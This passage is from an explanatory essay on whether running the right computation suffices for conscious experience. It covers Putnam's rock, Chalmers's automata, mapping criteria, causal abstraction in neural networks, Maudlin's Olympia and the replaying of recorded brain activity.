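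Mallah also limits how people may label the intermediate states. Otherwise, someone could relabel a single row of bits as a grid and claim that the machine computes with row and column numbers as two independent quantities, when both depend on the bit's place in the original row. Mallah therefore lets a computation use only labels that derive from the underlying system. The exception is when the system's own transitions treat the bits as a grid, as in a program that draws on a rectangular screen.

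The simulation principle means that one machine performs many computations at once, at different levels of detail. Mallah accepts this and holds that each computation describes something real about the machine, regardless of which one an observer prefers to look at. A computationalist then doesn't have to decide whether the laptop really performs the emulator's computation or the Commodore's, but still has to say which of the laptop's computations matter for experience.

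The simulation principle also applies to a later example of Block's, in which a computer controls a robot by calculating the path of every particle in a person's body. Block thinks that when the person would be doing philosophy, the computer is just calculating trajectories in a way that mimics someone doing philosophy. He admits that his argument for this is incomplete. Anyone who accepts the simulation principle will reject the contrast, because if the person's particles implement the computations of a mind, an accurate enough calculation of their paths does too.

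### Steps that a compiler removes

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular machine, and often changes the program to make it run faster. Suppose a program starts at 0, uses a loop to add 1 four times, and shows the result. The compiler might unroll the loop into four separate additions. Or it might work out the answer in advance and leave only an instruction to show 4, so no addition takes place when the program runs.

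According to *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, programmers normally call such a change correct if it preserves the program's externally visible behaviour, such as its exchanges with input and output devices. This is the net-effect definition with the function as the target.

The post's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. A straightforward program updates every cell at every step. A faster method, Hashlife, stores what happens to square patches of the grid. When a patch recurs, Hashlife looks up the state of its centre many steps later and skips the steps between. This works because nothing in Life spreads faster than one cell per step, so for a while nothing outside a large patch can affect its centre.

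Life can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can, so if some program has experiences, a Life pattern could implement it. The post suggests that a mind in such a pattern could not feel the difference between the two methods, because the rules of its world would be unchanged. But a program that can predict the final state of the whole grid could jump there in one step, skipping the mind's entire history. According to the post, this jump differs from Hashlife only in degree.

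The mind would not notice a gap, but that is weak evidence that nothing was missing. Noticing a gap and reporting it would be events in the Life pattern, which Hashlife gets right. A simulated person would remember the last ten minutes normally even if the program had skipped them.

Hashlife preserves the computation if the target is the state of the grid at a given time, but not if the target includes every state along the way. One reader commented under the post that Hashlife does not genuinely simulate Life because it skips steps. Among other explanations, *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* considers that programmers may lack compilers that treat self-awareness as an effect they must not remove. Programmers can already tell a compiler to keep particular intermediate values, but to protect experience this way, they would have to know which values matter.

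### Is any level privileged?

A computationalist could answer by naming a level at which the steps have to match, below which only net effects count. Neurons are an obvious choice, because they are separate cells and, to a first approximation, each one either fires or doesn't. One LessWrong respondent added that they are too large for quantum effects to be significant. That is a reason to expect a computer could simulate neurons, but not to think experience depends on them rather than on larger groups of cells. According to the discussion under *Intermediate States*, a neuron's firing rate also carries information, and the shape of each pulse might matter too.

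*Intermediate States* says that a model of the brain that left out too much might behave like a brain in a coma, talk gibberish, or gradually lose its sanity as errors built up. These failures would show that the model was too coarse to reproduce a person's behaviour. But even if a model behaved correctly, that would not show it was fine enough for experience, since Block's table would produce the right behaviour too.

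Bostrom's choice of synapses is more cautious. By the simulation principle, a machine that reproduces the computation at every synapse also performs whatever larger computations the synapses implement together, so including more detail is the safer way to copy a mind. But this doesn't show that synapses are the level that matters, because a machine that matched the brain only at a coarser level might have the same experiences.

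There is also a reason to prefer a coarser level. Another LessWrong respondent argued that people with different brains and different lives are all conscious, which would be hard to explain if consciousness required one finely specified program. Block makes a similar point about intelligence by imagining Martians who trade and converse with humans but process information differently. Block says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. However, choosing the coarsest level that preserves behaviour would leave only the function from inputs to outputs, which Block's table satisfies.

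The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed, as a condition for intelligence rather than experience, that a system must avoid an exponential explosion in the resources it needs. This would exclude the table, which on Block's figures grows by a factor of 10¹⁵ with every extra sentence from the judge. Block replies that human brains may not avoid such explosions either, but only postpone them for long enough. If postponing them is sufficient, a cleverly compressed table might qualify too. Even if Dennett's condition works, it doesn't select a level, because the five-gate and nine-gate adders both meet it.

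Block's primitive processors suggest another place to stop, the level below which explanations belong to electronics or physiology rather than cognitive science. This is a reasonable way to divide up explanations, although Block admits that the boundary is fuzzy. But whether something feels pain presumably doesn't depend on which field studies a particular part of the brain, so the boundary makes less sense as a condition for pain.

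A better reason might be that digital gates restore their signals, which makes small differences in voltage irrelevant whatever a user wants. However, differences become irrelevant at several levels of the same computer. Once an adder's outputs have settled, the rest of the machine behaves the same whichever of the two circuits produced them. A program that uses the sum continues in the same way whether the computer added the digits or looked up the answer. The irrelevance of these differences therefore gives no reason to treat one level as the one that matters over the others.

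If no level is privileged, the comparison between a machine and a brain continues down to the physics. We could then be sure that the machine shares the brain's experiences only if it matched the brain in every physical detail, and the computationalist would have given up substrate independence.

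## Does almost every object then perform almost every computation?

So far, people have chosen mappings for ordinary reasons. The calculator's designers, for example, picked voltage bands that their circuits could keep apart. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that if people may instead group physical states however they like, every ordinary object performs every computation of a certain kind. If running the right program is enough for experience, a rock would then have whatever experiences such programs produce. Putnam rejected computation as the basis for a theory of mind for this reason.

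### Putnam's proof

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument with a rock in the morning sun, whose temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. The target is the automaton that alternates between 0 and 1. If T and T+2 map to 0, and T+1 and T+3 map to 1, the warming rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, exactly as the automaton does. Other groupings turn the same four temperatures into runs of other automata:

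| Temperature | Alternates | Counts to 2 and restarts | Switches on and stays on |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 0 | Off |
| T+1 | 1 | 1 | On |
| T+2 | 0 | 2 | On |
| T+3 | 1 | 0 | On |

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the general proof, which has four steps:

1. Choose an object and a period, such as a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from natural clocks outside it keeps altering it.
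2. Choose an automaton that takes no inputs, and write down its run. Putnam's example goes ABABABA.
3. Cut the period into as many intervals as the run has states, here seven minutes. Let s₁ be the collection of all the total states the rock is in during the first minute, s₂ the collection for the second minute, and so on.
4. Map every state in s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ to A, and every state in s₂, s₄ and s₆ to B.

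The result satisfies the equation for implementation. Let Sᵢ be the automaton's state at step i of its run. The mapping Π takes sᵢ to Sᵢ, the physical change F takes the rock from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁, and the automaton's rule G takes Sᵢ to Sᵢ₊₁. So, at every step of the run,

Π(F(sᵢ)) = Sᵢ₊₁ = G(Sᵢ) = G(Π(sᵢ)).

The proof works only if the rock never repeats a state. If the rock were in the same state at 12:02 and 12:05, the mapping would have to assign both A and B to that state.

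To fit a longer run into the same period, we only need to divide that period into shorter intervals. A computer with all its data already in memory is also an automaton without inputs, so if some program could reproduce an hour of toothache, the rock would go through that program's states in seven minutes.

The philosopher John Searle made a similar but less detailed argument in 1990. He argued that a wall has so many atoms that some pattern among them should match the 0s and 1s of the word processor WordStar as it runs. He concluded that whether something computes depends on how an observer interprets it. Ian Hinckfuss had earlier suggested that the microscopic activity in a pail of water might happen to match a human program for a moment. These arguments rely on the huge number of parts in a wall or a pail of water, while Putnam's requires only one object that keeps changing.

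The result is weaker for automata with inputs and outputs, because a rock doesn't answer questions. For these, Putnam claimed only that an object that gives the right outputs for its inputs implements every automaton with the same input-output behavior. If he is right, this would still undermine the reply that Block's lookup table might lack experience because it doesn't follow Aunt Bertha's algorithm, since the table would follow it under some mapping.

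### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers finds two faults in the proof, both concerning events that did not happen. First, the rock's transitions were unreliable. If a cloud had passed at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that the mapping doesn't cover. Second, most automata have states that don't occur in a given run, and Putnam's mapping doesn't pair those states with anything in the rock. Putnam reproduced only a trace, the list of states from a single run. A trace of a calculator adding 2 and 2 doesn't show how it would add 3 and 5.

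The counterfactual condition excludes the rock because a rock at temperature T in the evening would probably cool. Causal accounts exclude it because the sun, rather than the rock's being at T, causes it to warm to T+1. A system can meet the counterfactual condition without meeting the causal one. Suppose a timer raises a hot plate's temperature by one degree a minute, and a rock on the plate always warms with it. The rock reliably goes from T to T+1, but the timer causes the change. If we count the timer as part of the system, the system can meet the causal requirement too.

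In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends only the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. Whether that threatens computationalism depends on whether events that never happen can matter to experience.

Chalmers also shows that some very simple objects meet the counterfactual condition for every automaton without inputs. Such an object needs two parts. One is a clock, which goes reliably through a series of states whatever happens around it. The other is a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Take an automaton in which A and B alternate, and so do C and D, with no way of getting from one pair to the other. This mapping implements it:

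| | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock at an odd number | A | C |
| Clock at an even number | B | D |

The object alternates between A and B with the dial at 1, and would have alternated between C and D if someone had set the dial to 2. All four states have physical counterparts, and every transition is reliable. An automaton with more separate sequences needs more dial positions, and Chalmers thinks most physical systems contain something that works as a dial, such as marks on a rock.

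Chalmers attributes the problem to the use of automata without inputs. Such an automaton follows a single path from each starting state, like a wind-up toy, whereas a person would have responded differently if the world had been different. But adding inputs does not solve the problem. Imagine that one machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 in either case. If the simple machine is given a dial and a memory that records all its inputs, each possible series of inputs leaves it in a different physical state. An observer can map that state to whatever state the prime-testing machine would have reached. The simple machine then implements the prime tester, although it never checks whether a number is prime.

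By the same construction, two people who behave alike would have the same computational states if each carried a dial and a video camera. Chalmers adds that Block's table might implement every automaton that gives the right replies, though this depends on what happens at the end of a finite table.

One might suspect that the observer is doing the computing, because someone has to work out the prime tester's states before pairing them with the simple machine's memory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Copeland rejects mappings that people build by first choosing a computation and then cutting up the physical process to fit it. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* points out that the same trick works with a list of whole numbers, by pairing step N of any computation with the number N. Such a mapping only lists the steps, which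 is a good reason to distrust it. But a mathematical mapping exists whether or not anyone has worked it out, so a theory of experience has to explain what is wrong with the mapping itself.

### Separate parts

Chalmers responds by requiring computational states to have parts. In a combinatorial-state automaton, each state consists of several components, and a rule determines each component's next value from the current values of all the components. A physical system implements the automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate physical region and the regions affect one another as the rules specify.

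A two-digit binary counter, which goes 00, 01, 10, 11 and back to 00, shows what this rules out. Its right-hand digit changes at every step, and its left-hand digit changes whenever the right-hand one is 1. In a chip, each digit has its own circuit. If someone forces the left-hand circuit from 0 to 1 while the counter is at 01, the counter will be at 11 and should go to 00 next. The temperature of a whole rock can't pass this test, because nobody can change one digit without changing the temperature that also stands for the other. A successful mapping would need two regions of the rock that influence each other in the right way. For a computation with billions of interacting parts, there is no reason to expect an ordinary rock to contain suitable regions.

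The separate regions are essential because, without them, an observer could define "the left-hand digit is 1" as "the rock is at any of the temperatures that map to 10 or 11", and define the other digit the same way. Chalmers shows that any system implementing the version without parts would then also implement the version with parts.

Even this account counts some strange systems as performing computations. In one such system, each of three regions records the complete contents of all three, plus the latest input, at every step. Each region then contains enough information for an observer to map it to whatever value the computation requires. But the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer, which no realistic system could achieve. Chalmers thinks a correct account should exclude such systems anyway, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal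 mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

The requirement may also be too strict. Ordinary computers use virtual memory, which moves data around as space becomes free, so a component of the program may have no fixed region. Chalmers suggests that the machine implements a larger computation that includes the addresses, and that this larger computation implements the program.

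Chalmers accepts that every object performs some computation, since everything implements an automaton with only one state. This threatens computationalism only if such trivial computations are enough for experience, whereas the original objection was that a rock performs complicated ones too.

### Limits on the mapping

Other philosophers directly restrict which mappings count. Godfrey-Smith requires physical states that share a label to be physically similar, which excludes Putnam's collections of unrelated moments. Chalmers had earlier avoided this approach because he doubted there was a suitable objective distinction between natural and unnatural groupings.

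In *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, Millhouse (2019) proposes ranking mappings by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that specifies them. The mapping must cover inputs as well as states and must also meet a counterfactual condition. In the calculator, one short rule about 0.8 and 2 volts covers many wires and every future sum. But a mapping under which a rock runs WordStar has to supply WordStar's state at each moment, because the rock's temperature indicates only the time, so the mapping can be hardly any shorter than a description of the program itself.

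This restriction also applies to the short mapping that makes the rock alternate between 0 and 1. Millhouse explains in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018) that the criterion depends on a mapping's length relative to the complexity of the machine. A two-state automaton is so simple that even a short mapping is long by comparison.

In Millhouse's version, implementation comes in degrees, so the calculator's mapping ranks above the rock's, but there is no set limit on how complicated a mapping may be. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Changing languages changes the length by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters when one mapping is a million times longer than another but could matter when two mappings are close in length.

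Anderson and Piccinini, in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, summarise a stricter proposal from their 2024 book, the robust mapping account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the mapping must meet three conditions:

- Each value of each variable in the computation has physical states that map to it, and these states belong to parts of the system.
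- Each physical transition between mapped states maps to the corresponding computational transition.
- Each physical state gives the same amount of information about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps to.

The rock that alternates between 0 and 1 can meet the first two conditions. Some temperatures map to 0 and others to 1, and during the morning the transitions match. It fails the third because an observer who knows that the temperature is T+3 can infer that this is the second 1 in the run, which can't be inferred from the automaton's being in state 1 alone. In a calculator, whether a wire is at 3.6 or 3.7 volts should make no difference to what an engineer can infer about the sum.

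Kersten (2026), reviewing Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation*, reports that they reject for the same reason an argument modelled on Chalmers's automaton constructions. They call a mapping "weak" if it meets only the first two conditions and "robust" if it meets all three. A robust mapping is "strong" if it also describes a system that somebody can use for computing.

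The third condition excludes the rock because the automaton repeats its states and the rock does not. But an automaton that only counts upwards never repeats a state, so the rock's temperature gives no more information than the count does. The program for a mind might not repeat its total state in an hour either. The requirement that the mapping cover each variable matters in such cases. A single neuron fires many times even if the whole brain never returns to the same state, so a rock temperature that stood for "this neuron is firing" would again give too much information.

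Anderson and Piccinini conclude that their account rules out even the modest claim that every object performs at least one computation. They don't use it to defend computationalism about experience, because they think consciousness probably also involves physical qualities that no computational description covers. Kersten finds their argument on this point slightly hasty.

The philosopher André Curtis-Trudel questions whether anyone needs to exclude the odd mappings. In a commentary for Brains Blog's *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?*, Curtis-Trudel notes that the same objects can be counted as 52 cards or as one deck. Neither answer is trivial, because each responds to a particular question. *Computation in Context* (2024) similarly treats computation as relative to a "labelling scheme" that scientists can have good reasons to choose. Anderson and Piccinini reply that the number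 of cards is an objective fact once someone has said how to divide up the objects, whereas an arbitrary mapping captures nothing about how a rock works. Whichever side is right, a scientist's purposes can't determine whether a brain is in pain.

### What tolerance adds

In Putnam's construction, the decoded state exactly equals the automaton's state at every step. The rock therefore satisfies the net-effect definition however small we make the tolerance ε.

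Loosening ε does let in more computations when the mapping is fixed. A broken calculator that always shows 9 is never wrong by more than 9 when someone adds two single digits, because the sum is between 0 and 18. If ε were 10, it would count as adding. It would also count as finding the difference between the digits, which is between 0 and 9. But there is a limit to how much a fixed mapping can admit in this way. If the decoded result r is within ε of two targets, t₁ and t₂, then

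|t₁ − t₂| ≤ |t₁ − r| + |r − t₂| < 2ε.

With an ε of 0.05, one result can't match two targets that are 0.1 or more apart, so a small tolerance admits only computations that are close to each other. The problem comes mostly from choosing the mapping freely, which admits unrelated computations even with zero tolerance.

Applying the repairs again requires deciding how much error to tolerate. Chalmers requires the right transition in "all (or perhaps most)" situations. If a system could fail in nearly every situation that didn't arise, the rock would again count as performing the computation, so someone has to decide how many failures to allow. Williams (2024), in *Grounded Computation & Consciousness*, requires mappings to survive small disturbances but leaves the standard to intuition. Even the robust mapping account's requirement of equal information may need some leeway. A chip warms up as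 it runs, and if the warmth shifts its voltages slightly, a precise reading could give some information about how long the run has lasted. Taken literally, the account might then exclude real computers.

A more complicated mapping can often make a poor match more accurate, so a limit on error rules out little without a limit on the mapping's complexity.

### Neural networks and unrestricted mappings

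Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, demonstrate this trade-off in artificial neural networks. Researchers who want to know which algorithm a network uses often rely on causal abstraction, which compares a causal model of the algorithm with the network. They test a proposed match by swapping parts of the network's internal state:

1. Run the network on one input, and record the part of its internal state that the mapping pairs with a variable in the algorithm.
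2. Run it on another input, but replace that part with the recorded one.
3. Make the same replacement in the algorithm, and compare the outputs.

The interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps that give matching outputs. Swapping is a more demanding test than matching a trace because it creates combinations that would not have occurred in an ordinary run.

Most researchers allow only linear mappings, which in these experiments amount to rotating or reflecting the network's internal state. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any reversible mapping of each layer is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five assumptions:

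- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different internal states in every layer.
- Every layer has some internal state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough suitably ordered neurons to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof covers swaps that use values the network can reach from its inputs. The second assumption plays the same role as Putnam's principle that a rock never repeats a state and Chalmers's input memory. If every input leaves a distinct trace inside the system, a flexible enough mapping can assign any label to that trace.

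In their experiments, Sutter's team trained additional neural networks to serve as mappings. In one task, a network had to determine whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that both pairs contained matching items or neither did. A small three-layer network learned this with more than 99 per cent accuracy. The other task used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Given a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names and then picks one.

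| Network | Had it learned the task? | Accuracy with flexible mappings |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, trained | Yes | Nearly perfect for two algorithms, about 50% for a third |
| Three-layer network, random settings | No | Over 80% |
| Pythia 410M, trained | Yes | Nearly perfect |
| Pythia 31M and 70M, trained | No | Lower than with random settings |
| Pythia, all sizes, random settings | No | 100% |

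The third algorithm copied the first item before working out the answer. Further experiments suggested that it failed because the mapping was not powerful enough. The other results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. A language model with random settings can't identify who received the mango, yet with the right mapping it perfectly matched an algorithm that can.

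The mapping seems to have contributed the missing ability. Its accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names that had not appeared in its training. They describe the perfect mapping in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, or fitting the particular examples instead of a general pattern. A computationalist could therefore require a mapping to work in new cases, as Horsman's group requires of a computer. This excludes some bad mappings, but other mappings in the experiments did work on new examples.

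Linear mappings followed the 410-million-parameter model's performance more closely as it learned. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to favour them for this reason, but say they cannot formally justify the preference. They also see no principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against its accuracy.

Chalmers's requirement of separate regions would exclude many linear mappings as well as the flexible ones, which mix a whole layer together before dividing it into variables. Researchers have found that one neuron in an artificial network often contributes to several concepts, and that information about a concept can be spread across many neurons. If brains store information this way too, a strict rule about location might exclude the computations that computationalists care about most.

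### Which computation goes with the experience?

Even if some combination of these repairs excludes rocks and walls, a brain would still perform many computations, and a theory of experience would have to specify which of them matter. Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, agrees that counterfactual and causal requirements greatly weaken Searle's wall example, but identifies three choices that remain even for a well-behaved machine.

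Describing an object as performing a computation requires choosing what its physical states mean and which of its features count as inputs and outputs. Percy describes a circuit with two inputs and two outputs. If we count only the first output, the circuit is an XOR gate. If we count only the second, it is an AND gate, and if we count both, it adds two binary digits. All three descriptions fit the circuit's causal structure, and none relies on a contrived mapping like Putnam's.

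The last choice is where to draw the system's boundary. Suppose a laptop displays a sum, and a robot reads the screen, performs a further calculation and speaks the answer. For a blind user, the relevant computation takes place in the laptop and the robot together. Brains are not isolated either, because they constantly exchange signals with bodies and surroundings. Engineers ignore influences below a threshold that suits their purposes, but this does not help set the boundary when the question is about conscious experience.

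Percy argues that every way of settling these choices weakens at least one of three attractive features of computationalism:

- Causal relevance: the computation makes a difference to what the system does.
- Substrate neutrality: Percy's term for substrate independence.
- Assignment discrimination: only a fairly small proportion of things are conscious.

A physical property such as quantum entanglement might give minds a definite boundary. However, a computer can simulate entanglement without having any, so requiring real entanglement would mean giving up substrate neutrality. Accepting every boundary preserves neutrality but greatly increases the number of conscious systems. A person beside a river would be one conscious system, and the person and river together would be another, since the larger system also carries out the person's computation. Counting only the largest computation would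 select the person and river together instead of the person alone.

Integrated information theory, which measures how strongly the parts of a system constrain one another, avoids this by counting only the system with the highest score as conscious. Percy objects that having the highest score has no effect beyond what the parts already do, which weakens the case that consciousness is causally relevant under the theory. The theory also attributes dim consciousness to some very simple systems.

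Percy doesn't think the trilemma refutes computationalism. A specific and sufficiently intricate algorithm might be rare in nature, and even an object with a huge number of atoms wouldn't necessarily contain it. But computationalists would have to specify the algorithm before anyone could look for it, and their present proposals are too loose. For example, one popular theory requires a system to broadcast information to several specialised modules. On a minimal reading, any component that sends information to two others with different jobs meets this requirement.

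Percy ends by suggesting that computationalists accept a world with vastly more minds than people normally suppose. Chalmers already accepts that one computer running two independent programs could have two minds. Separate minds for overlapping computations are harder to accept. A brain and the same brain minus one neuron perform almost the same computation. If each has its own experience, then someone with a headache is also billions of subjects with headaches.

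## Can parts that never act change what a system experiences?

The counterfactual condition excludes rocks and walls because it depends on what a system would have done with inputs it never received. In most machines, some of those responses would depend on parts that stay idle during the actual run. When a calculator adds 2 and 2, for example, the gates that would carry a 1 into the eighth column never switch. Without them, the calculator would perform this addition exactly as before but get some other sums wrong. This is no problem for a theory of calculators, but in a theory of experience it seems to mean that a part can help determine whether something is in pain without doing anything. *Computation and Consciousness* (Maudlin, 1989) uses this consequence to argue against computationalism.

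### Building Olympia

Maudlin asks how little physical activity a machine needs to run a program that supposedly produces an experience, such as a toothache. His argument starts with Klara, a Turing machine that runs this program. Klara could be made of anything, but Maudlin imagines clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. With one tape, Klara goes through a known series of steps and, by hypothesis, has a toothache.

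Maudlin then builds a second machine that makes the same changes to the same tape:

1. Put the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them during this run. If Klara returns to a trough, place a second trough at the later position and join the two with a pipe, so that they work as one.
2. Replace Klara with a simple arm that travels from left to right. It fills some troughs with a hose and knocks the plugs out of others, as the original run requires.
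3. Attach a float to each trough, latched at the water level that the trough has when Klara reaches it in the original run. Run a chain from each float to a copy of Klara, which a block of wood holds motionless in the state that Klara would be in at that step.

When the arm reaches a trough, it releases the latch. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays still and the arm moves on. If not, the float moves and pulls out the block, the arm stops, and that copy of Klara takes over. Another copy continues the program after the arm reaches the end.

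Maudlin calls the complete machine Olympia. It handles every possible tape correctly, so it meets the counterfactual condition for the whole program. But when it runs on the original tape, every copy of Klara stays still, and the only activity is an arm moving along a row of troughs.

Maudlin finds it no harder to understand how water in pipes could produce a toothache than how electrical impulses in neurons could, so the argument doesn't rely on hoses and troughs being the wrong materials for a mind.

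### Why the premises conflict

Suppose someone now takes away all the copies of Klara. The arm moves as it did before, but it would treat any other tape in the same way, because it doesn't respond to the water. By the counterfactual condition, it isn't running the program. Maudlin argues that three claims can't all be true:

- **Sufficiency:** Any machine that runs the program on this tape has the toothache.
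- **Necessity:** Nothing has the toothache unless it performs some nontrivial computation.
- **Supervenience:** If exactly the same physical activity takes place in two systems over a period, they have the same experiences during that period.

If performing the right computation is both necessary and sufficient for a toothache, then Olympia has one and the arm alone does not. But the physical activity is the same in both cases, so if experience supervenes on physical activity, the experience must be the same too.

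Maudlin's supervenience claim goes further than the common view that physically identical systems have identical experiences. Olympia and the bare arm aren't physically identical, since one has a vast amount of clockwork attached. Maudlin makes the stronger claim because he thinks a pain is complete at the time someone feels it, so an object that has no influence on the system during that time can't affect the pain. This fits with evidence that electrical stimulation of particular brain areas can produce pain and that recordings of brain activity vary with what people are thinking.

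Much smaller changes than removing the copies have the same effect. Someone could hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, touching nothing, so that the gears would jam if they started. Or the chains could slowly rust until they would break if a float pulled them. A computationalist who accepts the counterfactual condition has to say that the toothache stops when the chains become too weak, even though nothing has pulled on them. Maudlin compares this with removing pins from a pinball table in places where the ball never goes. Removing them changes the path the ball would have taken if someone had launched it differently, but doesn't change its actual path.

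If computationalism is only the claim that the right computation is enough for experience, it doesn't include the necessity claim. A computationalist could therefore consistently drop the necessity claim and accept that the arm alone has a toothache. But then a mechanism that ignores its input and repeats fixed movements can have the experience, and it is hard to see why the program mattered.

Dropping the counterfactual condition on mappings would be no better, because rocks would again perform the computation. Klein points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that Maudlin's argument doesn't need the claim that rocks compute everything. Maudlin assumes that counterfactual restrictions solve that problem, and the difficulty with Olympia comes from those restrictions.

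### What if only some of the backups fail?

The bare arm perfectly matches the program in its net effect on the actual tape. It makes every change to every trough in the right order, so the error is zero at each step as well as at the end. Neither a stricter tolerance nor a requirement to match the algorithm's intermediate results can exclude the arm, which fails only because of what it would do with other tapes.

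Real machines often fail in this way to some extent. A laptop with one bad memory cell can still run a program that never uses that cell. So what should a computationalist say if one in a thousand of Olympia's backups doesn't work?

The answer can't depend only on the number of broken backups. Suppose the run visits 1,000 troughs, each once, and someone prepares a new tape by tossing a coin for each trough. The chance that the new tape first differs from the original at trough k is (1/2)ᵏ, because the first k − 1 troughs must match and the next must differ. Olympia fails if the backup at the first trough that differs is broken.

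| Backups that don't work | Share of tapes on which Olympia fails |
|---|---|
| Only the first | 1 in 2 |
| Only the tenth | 1 in 1,024 |
| Only the last | About 1 in 10³⁰¹ |
| All except the first ten | About 1 in 1,024 |
| All 1,000 | Every tape except the original |

Breaking one backup can therefore do far more damage than breaking 990. With the original tape, though, the arm moves the same way in every row.

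If the counterfactual condition allows no failures, a single weak chain at the last trough removes the toothache, even though that chain would matter for only one tape in 10³⁰¹. If the condition allows some failures, it has to specify how many, and how much weight each tape gets. Coin tosses treat all tapes as equally likely, but a brain receives some inputs constantly and will never receive most of the others. An engineer can weight inputs by how often customers will use them, but it is unclear what would determine the weights for a toothache.

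A computationalist might say instead that the toothache gets weaker as more backups fail. This avoids a sudden change, but it doesn't remove Maudlin's conflict, because the supervenience claim rules out even a small difference in experience between two runs with the same activity.

### Does Olympia really run the program?

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to keep both computationalism and the claim that experience depends on activity. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, as a fragile glass tends to break when dropped. On Klein's account, computing activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing. The account requires no extra structure, so a system can run a program on some inputs and not on others.

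This fits ordinary judgements about the laptop. Its bad memory cell stops it from running the program only on inputs that need the cell, and the present input doesn't. Similarly, Klara could lose a gear that only other tapes would use and still have the toothache with this tape.

Klein's account has to treat Olympia and the bare arm alike, because the same changes occur in both. If the arm's movements count as running the program, then playing back a recording is enough for experience. It is better to say that neither machine runs the program on this tape. Sufficiency then doesn't imply that Olympia has a toothache, and the conflict disappears. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) reports another of Klein's objections that supports this choice, which is that Olympia is an oracle machine, one that receives some answers from outside instead of working them out. To set up the arm, someone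 must first find out what Klara does with this tape, just as the team behind Block's lookup table has to prepare the conversation in advance. *Conscious Computations* likewise objects that Maudlin confuses the computations that actually take place with an algorithm for computing a function.

Klein's proposal must still require a computer to respond to its input, because that requirement excludes rocks. The requirement is hard to reconcile with making experience depend only on activity.

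Suppose one of Klara's gears turns when a trough is full and another turns when it is empty. If the trough is full, the second gear stays idle. Removing that gear changes nothing in this step, but Klara would now treat an empty trough as full. If someone removes the idle gear at every step, Klara becomes as insensitive to the tape as the arm. So either the idle gears affect what Klara experiences, which conflicts with Maudlin's supervenience claim, or Klara can still have its toothache without responding to its input.

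Klein's best reply is probably that, in some machines, the part that acts also provides the alternative response. A freely moving float rises and falls with the water because of the same buoyancy, so removing one response would alter the part that produces the other. But this reply makes experience depend on how a machine is built as well as on its program. Maudlin ends up close to this position, suggesting that if a mind needs a certain program, the physical activity itself must support the program's counterfactuals. This preserves some substrate independence, since minds could still be made of silicon or water pipes, but running the program would no longer be enough.

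*The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), a reply to Maudlin, adds a different requirement, that the input must be an active cause of the computing. It concludes that Olympia doesn't compute, since the water doesn't cause the arm's movements. However, a small change to Olympia would meet this requirement. Suppose each trough releases a catch when it holds the expected amount of water, and the arm can't continue until this happens. The water now helps cause every step, yet the copies of Klara still do nothing, and removing them still wouldn't change the run.

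*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) requires the relevant causal structure to be intrinsic to the system, so disconnected backup machinery and added rulebooks don't count merely because an observer can describe what they would have done in a different setup. Olympia's copies are harder to exclude than a rulebook lying beside a machine, because chains connect them to the floats and they would take over in the same setup if the tape were different.

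### Replaying the activity of a brain

Maudlin's machines are far beyond what researchers could build, but neuroscientists already record the activity of single neurons and play it back into them. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) imagine doing this with a whole brain. A participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while equipment records every action potential (the brief electrical pulse neurons use to signal) in her brain. The technology is a long way off. The largest electrode array that Gidon and colleagues cite had 65,536 channels, while a human brain has tens of billions of neurons.

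The working hypothesis is that action potentials cause experience. Gidon and colleagues test it with three changes, asking each time whether the participant still sees green:

| What the experimenters do | What follows if she no longer sees green |
|---|---|
| Force every neuron to repeat its recorded voltages, whatever signals it receives from other neurons | The same firing can occur with and without the experience |
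| Continue the replay while using light to block the synapses between the neurons | Synapses matter even when they have no effect on the firing |
| Cut out the visual cortex, keep it alive, and continue the replay in both parts | Physical separation matters even though blocking the synapses did not |

The participant presses the button every time because the replay also drives the neurons that control her hand, so her report is no evidence that she sees anything. Anyone who thinks she still sees green after the surgery has little reason to object to further cuts, and will eventually have to accept that neurons scattered over a wide area can have an experience together.

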